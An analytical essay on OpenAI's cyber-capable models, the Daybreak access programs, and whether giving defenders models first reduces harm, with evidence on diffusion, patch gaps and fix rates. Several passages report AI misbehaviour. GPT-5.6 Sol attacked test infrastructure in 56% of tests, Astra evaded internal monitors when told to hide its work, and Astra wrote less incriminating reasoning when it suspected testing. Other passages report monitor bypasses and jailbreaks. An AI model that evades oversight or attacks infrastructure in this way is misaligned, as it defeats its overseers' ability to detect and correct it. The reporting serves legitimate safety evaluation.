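| Models | General and specialized models, with fewer restrictions for approved users through Daybreak Blue and Red |
| Codex | The agent software that connects a model to code, tools, tests and human reviewers |
| Codex Security | Scans for flaws, attempts to confirm them, and proposed patches |
| Patch the Planet | Security researchers who check findings and patches for open-source projects |
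| Daybreak Defense Network | Security companies that build the models into their own products and services |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Subsidized access, training and technical help for essential services |

OpenAI describes the work as a loop in which a defender lists the systems to protect, looks for flaws, confirms them, assigns someone to each, fixes them and proves that the fixes work. The partners mostly take on parts of this loop for customers. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, for example, Sophos uses the models to check whether an attacker could follow a suspected route into a customer's network, and SentinelOne uses them to help its experts analyze malware.

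OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber as High rather than Critical because it beat GPT-5.6 Sol only on some specialized tasks, and by too little to justify the higher rating. The discoveries OpenAI listed in the same post make the rating less clear-cut than it sounds. Besides the flaws in V8, the model had helped find three critical vulnerabilities in a popular database, more than 400 in an operating system's kernel that could give an attacker greater privileges, and at least five in a mobile operating system, some of which formed a working chain. OpenAI did not say how much its researchers had guided the model, and a need for human help may have kept it below Critical.

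The post also reflects the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI warned that models with reduced safeguards carried additional risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It advised customers to run them in sandboxes, away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to test those sandboxes regularly. The advice was sensible, but few customers are likely to build a better sandbox than OpenAI's own, which had failed a month earlier.

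A week later, Brockman advised organizations to get approval for Daybreak Blue before an emergency, so that they could use it to investigate an attack. His advice addressed the problem Hugging Face had faced, but Hugging Face had drawn a different lesson, that organizations should keep a capable model ready on their own computers. Blue makes a model less likely to refuse to help, but customers still have to send their logs, which may contain passwords, to someone else's servers.

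### The evidence that Astra was Critical

On 1 September, OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a firm finding that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra and published the details in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, and let it use the web and up to 64 helper agents. They monitored the work for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer. The experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account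 to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

In February, OpenAI didn't report how much human experts had contributed to finding bugs with GPT-5.3-Codex, but it designed the Astra tests so that experts could contribute almost nothing.

OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench because newer models had become too good at them for the results to be informative. Some of the replacement tests still distinguished Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol.

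| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding programs without source code (SRE-Bench, four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software similar to parts of OpenAI's own sandboxes (Sandbox Bench) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Attacking real software and hardware (Irregular's FrontierCyber) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long simulated attacks (Irregular's CyScenarioBench) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

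Another benchmark, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in V8. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warned that it may have memorized some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different V8 flaw from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set of tasks from 20 flaws published after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

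Irregular's results are also the best argument against the classification. Astra found serious new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. The framework requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, but the expert-led tests that OpenAI described produced complete attacks on only two, a browser and an operating system.

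OpenAI's finding still seems reasonable. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, while OpenAI let Astra use the web and a large team of agents for many hours, so a failure in Irregular's tests doesn't disprove a success in OpenAI's. But the definition depends heavily on the word "many", and OpenAI decides what it means. The Dukakis Institute, which wants a public registry of powerful AI systems, praised the company for disclosing facts against its own interest, but objected that OpenAI had created the scale, set the "Critical" threshold and done the assessment itself. Irregular's tests partly answer that objection because an outside company ran them, but Irregular did not decide on the level.

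### The safeguards at release

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed a report on Astra's safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. They had to protect against people using Astra for an attack and against Astra attacking something by itself.

OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On a set of deliberately difficult cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other systems monitored the conversation and could block an answer while Astra was still writing it. OpenAI could also make the model more cautious for accounts that looked risky. OpenAI's automated attackers found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. Four outside companies then found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for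 a serious one.

OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra to guard against misalignment. The monitor reads Astra's written reasoning and actions, and can pause or stop its work. OpenAI also reran difficult ExploitGym tasks with a tempting target nearby, to see whether a model would attack the test's infrastructure instead of doing the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

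OpenAI later added a warning that the absence of failures in such tests "does not establish reliability". One reason is that Astra's reasoning mentioned more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's that it might be in a test, so Astra may behave differently when it sees no sign of one. Astra also sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when the company instructed it to hide what it was doing, and it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. Its reasoning thus became less revealing at a time when OpenAI was relying more on reading it.

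The card also mentions the Frontier Risk Council, the group of outside defenders that OpenAI had promised in December 2025. The council had given feedback on scenarios for biological attacks, so it did exist and do some work, though OpenAI's earlier documents didn't mention it. OpenAI had said the council would start with cybersecurity, but the card's account of cyber threats doesn't mention it.

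### GPT-6.2 and the spread of the Critical rating

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. The new Astra kept its Critical rating for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The cheaper model, Sol, changed more. GPT-6 Sol was rated High in September, but GPT-6.2 Sol is rated Critical, and OpenAI markets it as the "go-to model for everyday work" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI went from its first Critical model to one intended for routine use in less than three months.

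The safeguards changed at least in scope. GPT-6.2 Astra was also High in AI self-improvement, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists threats from self-improvement as a separate part of the new card's safeguards section. The rules became slightly stricter for cyber defenders because Blue no longer reduced refusals, even for organizations that also had Red.

### The open letter and the frontline program

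In the last week of August, between the warning about Astra and its release, OpenAI published an open letter titled *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. More than 150 organizations from cybersecurity, technology, critical infrastructure, finance and AI supported it. The letter warned that attacks using AI would become much more common and sophisticated "in the coming months", and that defenders had limited time to prepare.

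It asked every organization to treat cyber defense almost like an ongoing emergency, fix its most dangerous weaknesses and find other ways to protect systems it couldn't patch. It said security companies should make AI tools usable for hospitals and water utilities, and judge their progress by how many organizations they protect and whether the fixes work. It asked governments to pay for defense where essential services can't afford it, and to "impose costs on attackers". It asked AI companies to provide access to models, funding, training and practical help.

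Most of this is hard to disagree with, which probably helped OpenAI find 150 supporters. The letter sets no amounts or deadlines, and doesn't ask AI companies to delay a dangerous model while others patch their systems. It treats the worldwide spread of cyber capabilities as a fact to prepare for and even as a possible "net positive", on the grounds that no single company should control the future.

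OpenAI acted on its part of the letter on 3 September, the day it released Astra, by committing $1 billion to defenders of essential services. That same week, its second gathering of utilities brought together companies from 40 states and the District of Columbia that serve more than half of the US population. In the program's pilot, local governments and water systems would learn to check findings and organize repairs. OpenAI also published the design of what it calls a Defense Factory so that other organizations could copy it. In this operation, agents continually look for flaws and prepare tested fixes for people to review.

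### Condition, delay or parallel program

OpenAI handled the Critical finding differently from the High finding in February, and not always to the benefit of defenders.

| | GPT-5.3-Codex, February | GPT-6 Astra, August and September |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI announced the finding | With the release | Almost four weeks before the release |
| What OpenAI held back at first | Full API access | Parts of training, the release itself and advanced cyber use |
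| Who got the model first | Users of Codex, under monitoring | A limited set of Daybreak organizations |
| Fewer refusals for defenders | Trusted Access opened the same day | A small group of testers, with Blue to follow |
| Money for defenders | $10 million in credits | $1 billion, mainly in subsidized access |

OpenAI made Astra's release conditional on controlling who could use its most dangerous skills, and it counted trusted access among the safeguards that its leadership had found sufficient. It called helping defenders repair their systems a "central pillar" of its approach to safety but did not make that a condition of release. It set no minimum number of flaws that defenders had to fix, or of organizations that had to be ready, before Astra could come out.

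OpenAI said that it used the delay to strengthen its protections against misuse and unauthorized actions by the model. Defenders could have used those weeks to patch their systems, but without Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went first to selected Daybreak organizations and would reach paying ChatGPT customers and developers "in the coming days". A few days is very little time to find a flaw, write a patch and install it. Those organizations also started with the full cyber safeguards, so most of them could not yet use the abilities that had made Astra Critical.

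The defensive work was therefore mainly a parallel program, much larger than in February but no more closely tied to the release decision. When preventing misuse conflicted with helping defenders, OpenAI gave priority to preventing misuse. It said the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it wanted, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) pointed out that this would stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work. OpenAI responded that it would adjust the safeguards and widen access through Daybreak over time.

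The system card reports that, with ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build an exploit that proves a flaw is real and 7.4% of requests to imitate an attacker for a security test. With the reduced safeguards planned for Daybreak Blue, it completed 92% and 76.9%, along with every request to find, analyze and patch vulnerabilities. OpenAI presented these figures as evidence that Blue preserves what defenders rely on. But at the end of November, almost three months after the release, Blue by itself still did not reduce Astra's refusals.

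## The argument for equipping defenders first

OpenAI expects attackers to have models much like its own before long. It thinks defenders should therefore get the best models early and use the time to repair their systems. OpenAI has made this case piece by piece since December 2025. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Attack and defense draw on the same skills, so a model that is good at one will be good at the other.
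2. Other developers will soon make comparable models widely available.
3. Until then, defenders have an advantage, because they can read their own code and use the best models first.
4. Defenders will fix the flaws they find before attackers use them.
5. Early, broad access for defenders therefore lowers the total harm from cyberattacks.

OpenAI wrote in its December post, *Strengthening cyber resilience*, that defensive and offensive work often rely on "the same underlying knowledge and techniques". In February, it said it would put its most capable models "in the hands of defenders first", because other companies would soon have similar ones. By April, OpenAI thought such AI would "almost certainly" spread around the world, but it wrote that it was still an open question whether democratic societies could turn a "temporary capability lead" into a lasting advantage for defense. It argued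 against limiting cyber models to a very small group of approved partners, since criminals would use whatever tools they could get.

OpenAI names the defenders' two advantages in *The defender's window is closing*, which describes its Defense Factory. A chart in it shows the cyber capability of frontier models (the most advanced ones), defenders and open-weight models over time. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. OpenAI calls the defenders' head start over attackers who use such models the "defender's window". The chart has no numbers, so it is only an illustration of the argument, not evidence for it.

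OpenAI says the least about whether defenders will fix flaws in time. Brockman wrote only that AI would make it "much easier" for defenders to find and fix them.

### The same skills, but different amounts of work

The V8 research is good evidence that attack and defense skills overlap, because finding a flaw and proving it meant building an attack. But an attacker may need only one working exploit, while a defender has to find many flaws, decide which ones matter, write patches that don't break anything and get those patches onto every affected machine. If a model makes finding flaws ten times faster, it speeds up much of the attacker's job but only the first part of the defender's.

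Brockman replies that AI also has skills that mainly help defenders. OpenAI is training its models to write "superhumanly secure code", and he expects them to use mathematical proofs to verify that software is secure. If this works, it could permanently favor defense. But secure new code doesn't remove the flaws in old code, and attackers will be searching for those flaws in the next few months.

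### How soon attackers get comparable models

The best current estimate, from the research group Epoch AI, is that open-weight models trail the leading models in cyber capability by six to seven months. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an index of cybersecurity tests. The top open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led with 171. Some scores are based on only a few tests.

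The figure of six to seven months is measured back from October. But Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish its weights two weeks later, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). If Z.ai kept to that schedule, attackers could download a model of roughly this standard four to six months after OpenAI released one. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares release dates and finds a similar gap of four to seven months for two earlier open-weight models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

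Defenders don't get all of this gap, because they often have to wait for access. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but 88 days later, at the end of November, Daybreak Blue still didn't reduce the model's refusals. If open-weight models take six to seven months to match Astra, defenders with only Blue had by then lost 42% to 49% of their head start on the work that Astra refuses. Organizations with Red access lost much less.

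The safeguards on an open-weight model do little to slow attackers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models under restricted access, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Cost isn't much of an obstacle either. The programmer jyn writes in *a year to fix security* that almost anyone with some savings could run the Flash version of the model day and night, with a program repeating attacks "in a for loop".

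The evidence for diffusion is now so strong that it threatens another part of the argument, the head start for defenders. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed in June with the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries that it was too late to keep AI's offensive skills away from malicious users. If he is right, defenders no longer have a head start on those skills. Fasano and colleagues describe the same thing happening with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company restricted in April so that defenders could use it first. By late September, they wrote that comparable models "have now arrived".

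A stronger frontier model can give defenders a new head start, and GLM-5.3 is still well behind Astra on Epoch's index. But that head start covers only what the new model can do and older ones can't. OpenAI concedes in its April plan that criminals don't need the most advanced models to cause real harm. A head start with Astra doesn't help defenders against an attacker who gets in with a leaked password and a much weaker model.

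### What defenders have that attackers lack

Access to source code gives a company an advantage over attackers when its software is private. The advantage is smaller for open-source software, which attackers can also read and which most private software depends on. Models are also getting better at working without source code. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview studied 21 patches for the core of Windows without the source code and built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the system.

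Defenders also know how their systems fit together and have permission to change them. Brockman says he asked GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available version, to check his personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 problems, including an insecure version of a common code library and settings that would have let someone forge emails from him. It then spent an hour fixing them through his accounts. An outsider could have found some of these problems just as easily, but couldn't have fixed them.

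Brockman thought many of the 13 problems were probably not exploitable on their own. His site was also an especially easy one to fix, because he owned it, needed nobody's approval and had no customers to inconvenience.

### Whether defenders fix the flaws they find

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the best example of equipping defenders first at scale. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", and that others may have to put aside everything else to do the same.

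Anthropic's larger effort, Project Glasswing, has produced far more findings than confirmed fixes. Since April 2026, Anthropic has given selected companies and open-source groups access to Mythos to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some flaws directly to open-source maintainers and records them in a public ledger. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, has counted the entries. The September figures are from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The November figures are from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), except the number of reports awaiting a fix, which is from Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

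| | Early September | Early November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, including unchecked ones | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In two months, the number of reports waiting for a fix more than doubled, while the number of fixes rose by 15. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn or marked as duplicates.

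These figures make Glasswing look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Many of the reports were also recent, and the ledger may not yet include every patch that maintainers have made. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic had confirmed 629 patches among 5,087 vulnerabilities, or 12%, by the end of November. VulnCheck's November count has almost the same total, 5,083 fixed and unfixed reports, so the two probably cover nearly the same flaws. Maintainers are unlikely to have written 400 patches in a few weeks after writing so few in the previous two months, so some of the increase probably comes from Anthropic checking on older reports. Even at 12%, most of the flaws were still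 open nearly eight months after the project began.

Some findings haven't reached a maintainer. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which Anthropic's staff had been able to review about 6,000. The new service sends free scans to projects that request them. VulnCheck objects that it shifts the checking onto maintainers, and says cURL's maintainers didn't accept 19 of its 34 published reports as vulnerabilities.

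Unfixed flaws do harm only if someone exploits them, and attackers ignore most of them. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, a November article on the technology site Clubic. If the flaws in the 4,866 unfixed Glasswing reports were typical, attackers would exploit about 68 of them. The actual number could be lower, since VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, though many of the 442 are new.

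This makes the backlog less alarming, but it also makes a count of patches a poor measure of how many attacks defenders have prevented. If the 629 patches were a random sample, about nine of them would have removed a flaw that attackers were going to use. Defenders can prevent more attacks by fixing the most exposed flaws first, if they can identify them. The number of exploited flaws can also grow while their share stays the same. The Clubic article reports more than 100,000 recorded flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. At 1.4%, that is at least 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 700 the year before.

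In October 2026, so many critical flaws became public that people began calling it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. He also thought that the strain on security teams "seems like the system working", because more people were now trying to patch the internet. Both could be true, since many disclosures are what one would expect if defenders were finding flaws first, but attackers can exploit those flaws until people install the patches.

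OpenAI proposes to tackle the backlog by automating the work that follows discovery. It tried this on its own systems in a sprint involving more than 250 people. AI agents merged duplicate reports, which made up 37% of the findings, and tried to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the software. They reproduced 19.5% of the findings, and the false-positive rate after this check was 0.81%. Codex wrote all the patches, and OpenAI had to reverse only 0.53% of them.

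If other organizations can get similar results, fixing vulnerabilities may stop being the bottleneck. But OpenAI was working on its own code, with its own engineers and unusually good access to its models, while Glasswing's reports go to maintainers who may have none of these advantages. Even OpenAI found that some patches its engineers had accepted weren't yet running on all its machines.

### When a patch reveals the flaw

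A patch shows attackers which lines of code were wrong. In open-source software, the corrected code is often public before the update reaches users, an interval known as the patch gap. Attackers used to need considerable skill and time to turn a patch into an attack, which gave users some protection while they waited.

Epoch AI tested whether that protection still holds. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), Ament, Edelman and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files from the computer of anyone who visited the attacker's webpage with one of those versions. The experiment took place offline. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that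 the researchers couldn't do the same with Chrome, though better prompting or a stronger model might change that.

Mozilla is the best example of defenders fixing flaws quickly, but it also shows how fixes can help attackers. It fixed hundreds of bugs, and each fix could, in principle, have given an attacker a clue. Leaving the bugs alone would be worse, since attackers with similar models would eventually find many of them anyway. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the organization normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. This helps, but attackers can still see the code.

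Defenders therefore have to meet two deadlines. Let L be the time it takes for attackers to get a model comparable to the one defenders are using. Let a be the time defenders wait for access, f the time they need to find and fix a flaw, d the time users take to install the fix, and e the time an attacker needs to turn the published fix into an attack. Defenders stay ahead, roughly, if

a + f < L and d < e.

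OpenAI's argument is mostly about the first condition. With L at 180 to 210 days and a at 88 days, as for Blue users of Astra, f must be less than about 92 to 122 days. Giving defenders earlier access makes this easier. But it does nothing for the second condition, because once the fix is public, the attacker no longer needs a model good enough to find the flaw. After its own experiments with patches, Anthropic advised installing them faster. Software makers can also shorten the gap by releasing an update as soon as the corrected code becomes public.

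### Organizations without security staff

A head start is most useful to organizations with enough people to act on it. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts welcomed faster discovery but considered repairs the bottleneck. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* suggests how much work is involved. It proposes a six-week surge in which leaders pause less important projects, pay for dedicated staff and appoint an executive to take responsibility. A company like Ramp, which according to the playbook fixed about 100 issues in six days, can do this, but a small hospital may have no engineers to reassign.

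One reply is that the hospital doesn't need to find flaws itself, because it only has to install the updates once its software makers fix them. But hospitals and utilities often install updates slowly because they can't easily take their systems offline. Faster patching by software makers can therefore put them at greater risk for a time, because it gives attackers more clues about flaws in systems that haven't been updated yet.

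Z.ai draws a different conclusion from similar premises. Baptista and Chen report that it wants small security teams and open-source developers to have advanced defensive tools too, instead of leaving a few companies in control of them. Defenders can use an open-weight model without an application, contract or identity check, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help them. Hugging Face had already used the older GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack after commercial models refused. But attackers get the model at the same time as most defenders, since only selected partners had two weeks to test GLM-5.3 early. OpenAI's approach gives approved defenders a longer head start but excludes some of the people who most need the tools.

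OpenAI concludes that access should be both early and broad. When a company approves more people, they can fix more flaws, but it also becomes harder to keep attackers out.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026

By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. They reported the weaknesses to the US government. The National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies did not announce a pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), but wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They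 had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

This is close to the policy OpenAI argued against in April, when it said that limiting powerful cyber tools to a few partners missed the point. The two positions are partly compatible, since the April plan was about access to models and OpenAI has always withheld details of unfixed flaws. But the new safeguards also limit what the models will do, including for researchers who want to find and repair weaknesses.

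The companies had good reasons to treat cryptography differently. An ordinary flaw is in one program, whose owner can patch it, but a weakness in a cryptographic method can affect every product that uses the method. The makers of those products have to agree on a replacement, install it and keep old and new systems compatible, which can take years. In the terms used above, f and d can both be much longer than L. Some harm is also irreversible, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages today and read them once an attack becomes practical.

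Defenders' usual advantages don't help much either. Cryptographic methods are normally public, so attackers can study them as easily as defenders can. Earlier access to a strong model helps defenders find a weakness sooner, but it does much less to help them replace the flawed method faster. The case for equipping defenders first is therefore strongest for flaws that one owner can fix quickly, and weakest for flaws in something everyone shares and nobody can replace quickly.

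Keeping the findings secret may not delay their spread for long. Goldwasser (2026), a cryptographer, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs. OpenAI makes the same point about the spread of models. Prompted by the cryptography announcements of 3 December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model trailed by 93 days overall. Finding a new cryptographic attack may take abilities that his general comparison doesn't capture, so the real delay could be much longer.

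The case also raises the question of who counts as a defender. The NSA protects American government systems, but it also intercepts foreign communications, and an unrepaired weakness could help it do so. The engineers who maintain encryption software have a clearer interest in fixing the weakness, but they can't start until someone tells them about it.

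## Were the benefits to defenders measured?

OpenAI's argument for equipping defenders first depends on defensive uplift, or how much better defenders do with a model than without it. Measuring uplift requires comparing the two. OpenAI has published many figures about its work for defenders, but hardly any come from such a comparison.

### Five kinds of figures

| Kind of figure | Examples from OpenAI | What is missing |
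|---|---|---|
| Resources given | $10 million in API credits; $1 billion in Daybreak access | How much defenders used, and for what |
| Activity | Scans of 30 million commits; about 2,000 organizations and workspaces with Daybreak access | What changed because of the scans or the access |
| Tool performance on a test | Aardvark's 92% recall; a fall of more than half in false positives | The false-positive rate itself, and results for other tools or people on the same code |
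| Flaws found | 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings in 30 days | How many were real and exploitable, and how many someone else would soon have found |
| Outcomes | 458 patches that maintainers accepted; 70,000 findings that people marked as fixed | Whether the fixes reached users, whether they came faster than before, and whether intrusions fell |

OpenAI hopes each row leads to the next. Credits pay for scans, a good scanner finds real flaws, and maintainers fix them. But a finding can be wrong, or a maintainer can be too busy to read it, so a large number in one row is weak evidence about the rows below it.

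News coverage can also make a figure sound like stronger evidence than it is. OpenAI's system had classified 500,000 findings as fixed. SecurityWeek wrote that they had been "resolved automatically", which sounds as though the software had made the repairs.

One of the few figures with a comparison concerns the fuzzing lab that Trail of Bits built in less than a day. According to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI upgrades GPT-5.5-Cyber, boosts exploit success, and launches Patch the Planet*, OpenAI said human experts would have needed two to three weeks. That would make the model at least ten times as fast, counting only working days. But the two to three weeks is an estimate, since no second team built the same lab by hand. A fuzzing lab also only helps people find flaws, so building one faster doesn't necessarily get flaws fixed sooner.

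### What the system cards measured

In its December 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that advances in cyber capability were bringing "meaningful benefits for cyberdefense" as well as new risks. As an example, it cited rising capture-the-flag scores, which measure offensive skill, but it gave no figure for the benefits.

The system cards have the same gap. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex included 240 attempts at simulated network attacks, 16 in each of 15 scenarios. OpenAI compared the results with those of earlier models and with its thresholds, and outside testers ran their own attacks. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Irregular calculated the average cost of a successful attack. Neither card gives the average cost of a successful repair.

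In these two cards, the closest measure of benefit to defenders is how helpful the model was with legitimate security requests. The GPT-5.2-Codex card reported "minimal regression" in helpfulness on harmless cyber requests and a small drop on high-risk dual-use ones. On the day OpenAI marketed the model for "defensive cybersecurity", the card's only result about serving defenders was this slight decline. GPT-5.3-Codex was more helpful than GPT-5.2 Thinking with legitimate work. The later card for GPT-6 Astra reported how often the model completed defenders' requests under different safeguards.

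None of these results compares defenders who had the model with defenders who didn't. The results matter because a model that refuses to help can't produce any uplift, but a model could answer every request and still waste its user's time with wrong answers.

The offensive tests don't measure uplift either, since the model works alone in them. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI wrote that uplift for attackers often means reducing "human, temporal, or cost bottlenecks". Researchers could measure uplift for defenders the same way, in hours of work, days until a fix, or money spent.

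OpenAI had done part of such a comparison for the biology tests in the same card. To compare the models with people, it had 19 scientists with PhDs answer questions about lab protocols and 12 experts take a separate troubleshooting test. It reported no human results for its cyber tests. It had little reason to collect them for defense, because its Preparedness Framework requires it to assess a model's potential harms but not its benefits.

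### Andrew MacPherson and React

OpenAI's most detailed story about a defender is in its announcement of GPT-5.2-Codex. Andrew MacPherson, a principal security engineer at Stripe-owned Privy, wanted to see how well GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could help with real vulnerability research. He used it with other coding agents to study React2Shell, a critical flaw in React that had become public a week earlier.

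MacPherson first showed the model the patch for React2Shell and asked it to identify the flaw. Several attempts failed. He then tried a larger number of prompts, adjusting them as he went, and that failed too. Finally, he led the model through a security researcher's usual steps: setting up a local copy of the software to test, considering where an attacker could get in, and using fuzzing to send it malformed input.

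While trying to reproduce React2Shell, the model came across behavior that MacPherson did not expect from either the flaw or the patch. Following this up led to previously unknown vulnerabilities, which he reported privately to the React team. The process took a week. On 11 December, the team published three new vulnerabilities. OpenAI is unclear about how many of them MacPherson found. It mentions one in its introduction, a flaw that could expose an application's source code, but several in its longer account.

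OpenAI concluded that AI can "materially accelerate" defensive work. The case shows that a model can contribute to a valuable discovery in widely used software. But there is no way to know how long MacPherson would have taken without the model, so the case doesn't establish that it sped up his work. He was an expert, and a fresh patch showed him where to look. Other researchers were probably studying the same code, as often happens after a critical flaw becomes public. MacPherson also used other coding agents, which makes it hard to tell how much GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contributed.

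The model's attempts failed until MacPherson, an expert, chose the method. A programmer without his experience might have given up on the first day. This suggests that how much the model helps depends heavily on who is using it, and that an average across all users could hide large differences between them.

Such a result could also become outdated quickly. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed to identify the flaw behind a React patch. In Epoch AI's later test, GLM-5.3 completed the harder task of turning Firefox patches into working attacks, though React and Firefox are too different for a direct comparison.

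OpenAI also had a reason to publicize a success. If other engineers spent a week with the model and found nothing, that would be just as relevant to uplift, but it would be unlikely to appear in a launch post.

### What the government testers found

OpenAI saw support for equipping defenders in the new bugs that experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found with GPT-5.3-Codex. The result is encouraging because the experts worked for a government body with no product to sell, and they planned to report the bugs to the software's makers. But showing that the approach works would require knowing what the same experts could have found in the same time without the model, and whether the makers fixed the bugs. OpenAI's account includes neither, nor the number of bugs.

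The UK AI Security Institute's results on the same model were more precise. With up to 200 tries per request, its method for bypassing OpenAI's monitor produced a forbidden answer to about 78% of the requests in a set supplied by OpenAI. The card that reports this rate gives only a short description as evidence that the model helped defenders.

The American search took tens of hours. An expert can rarely spend that long on a single program that may have no serious flaws, but a model can do so for many programs at once. This suggests that models might increase the number of flaws found more than the number fixed, because people still have to review the findings.

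### Whether someone else would have found the flaws

A model's discovery of a flaw helps defenders less if someone else was about to report it. In June 2026, OpenAI's models found a 23-year-old flaw in the kernel of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. It was a use-after-free flaw, meaning that the program kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. Since reviewers had missed it for that long, they probably wouldn't have found it the following month without AI.

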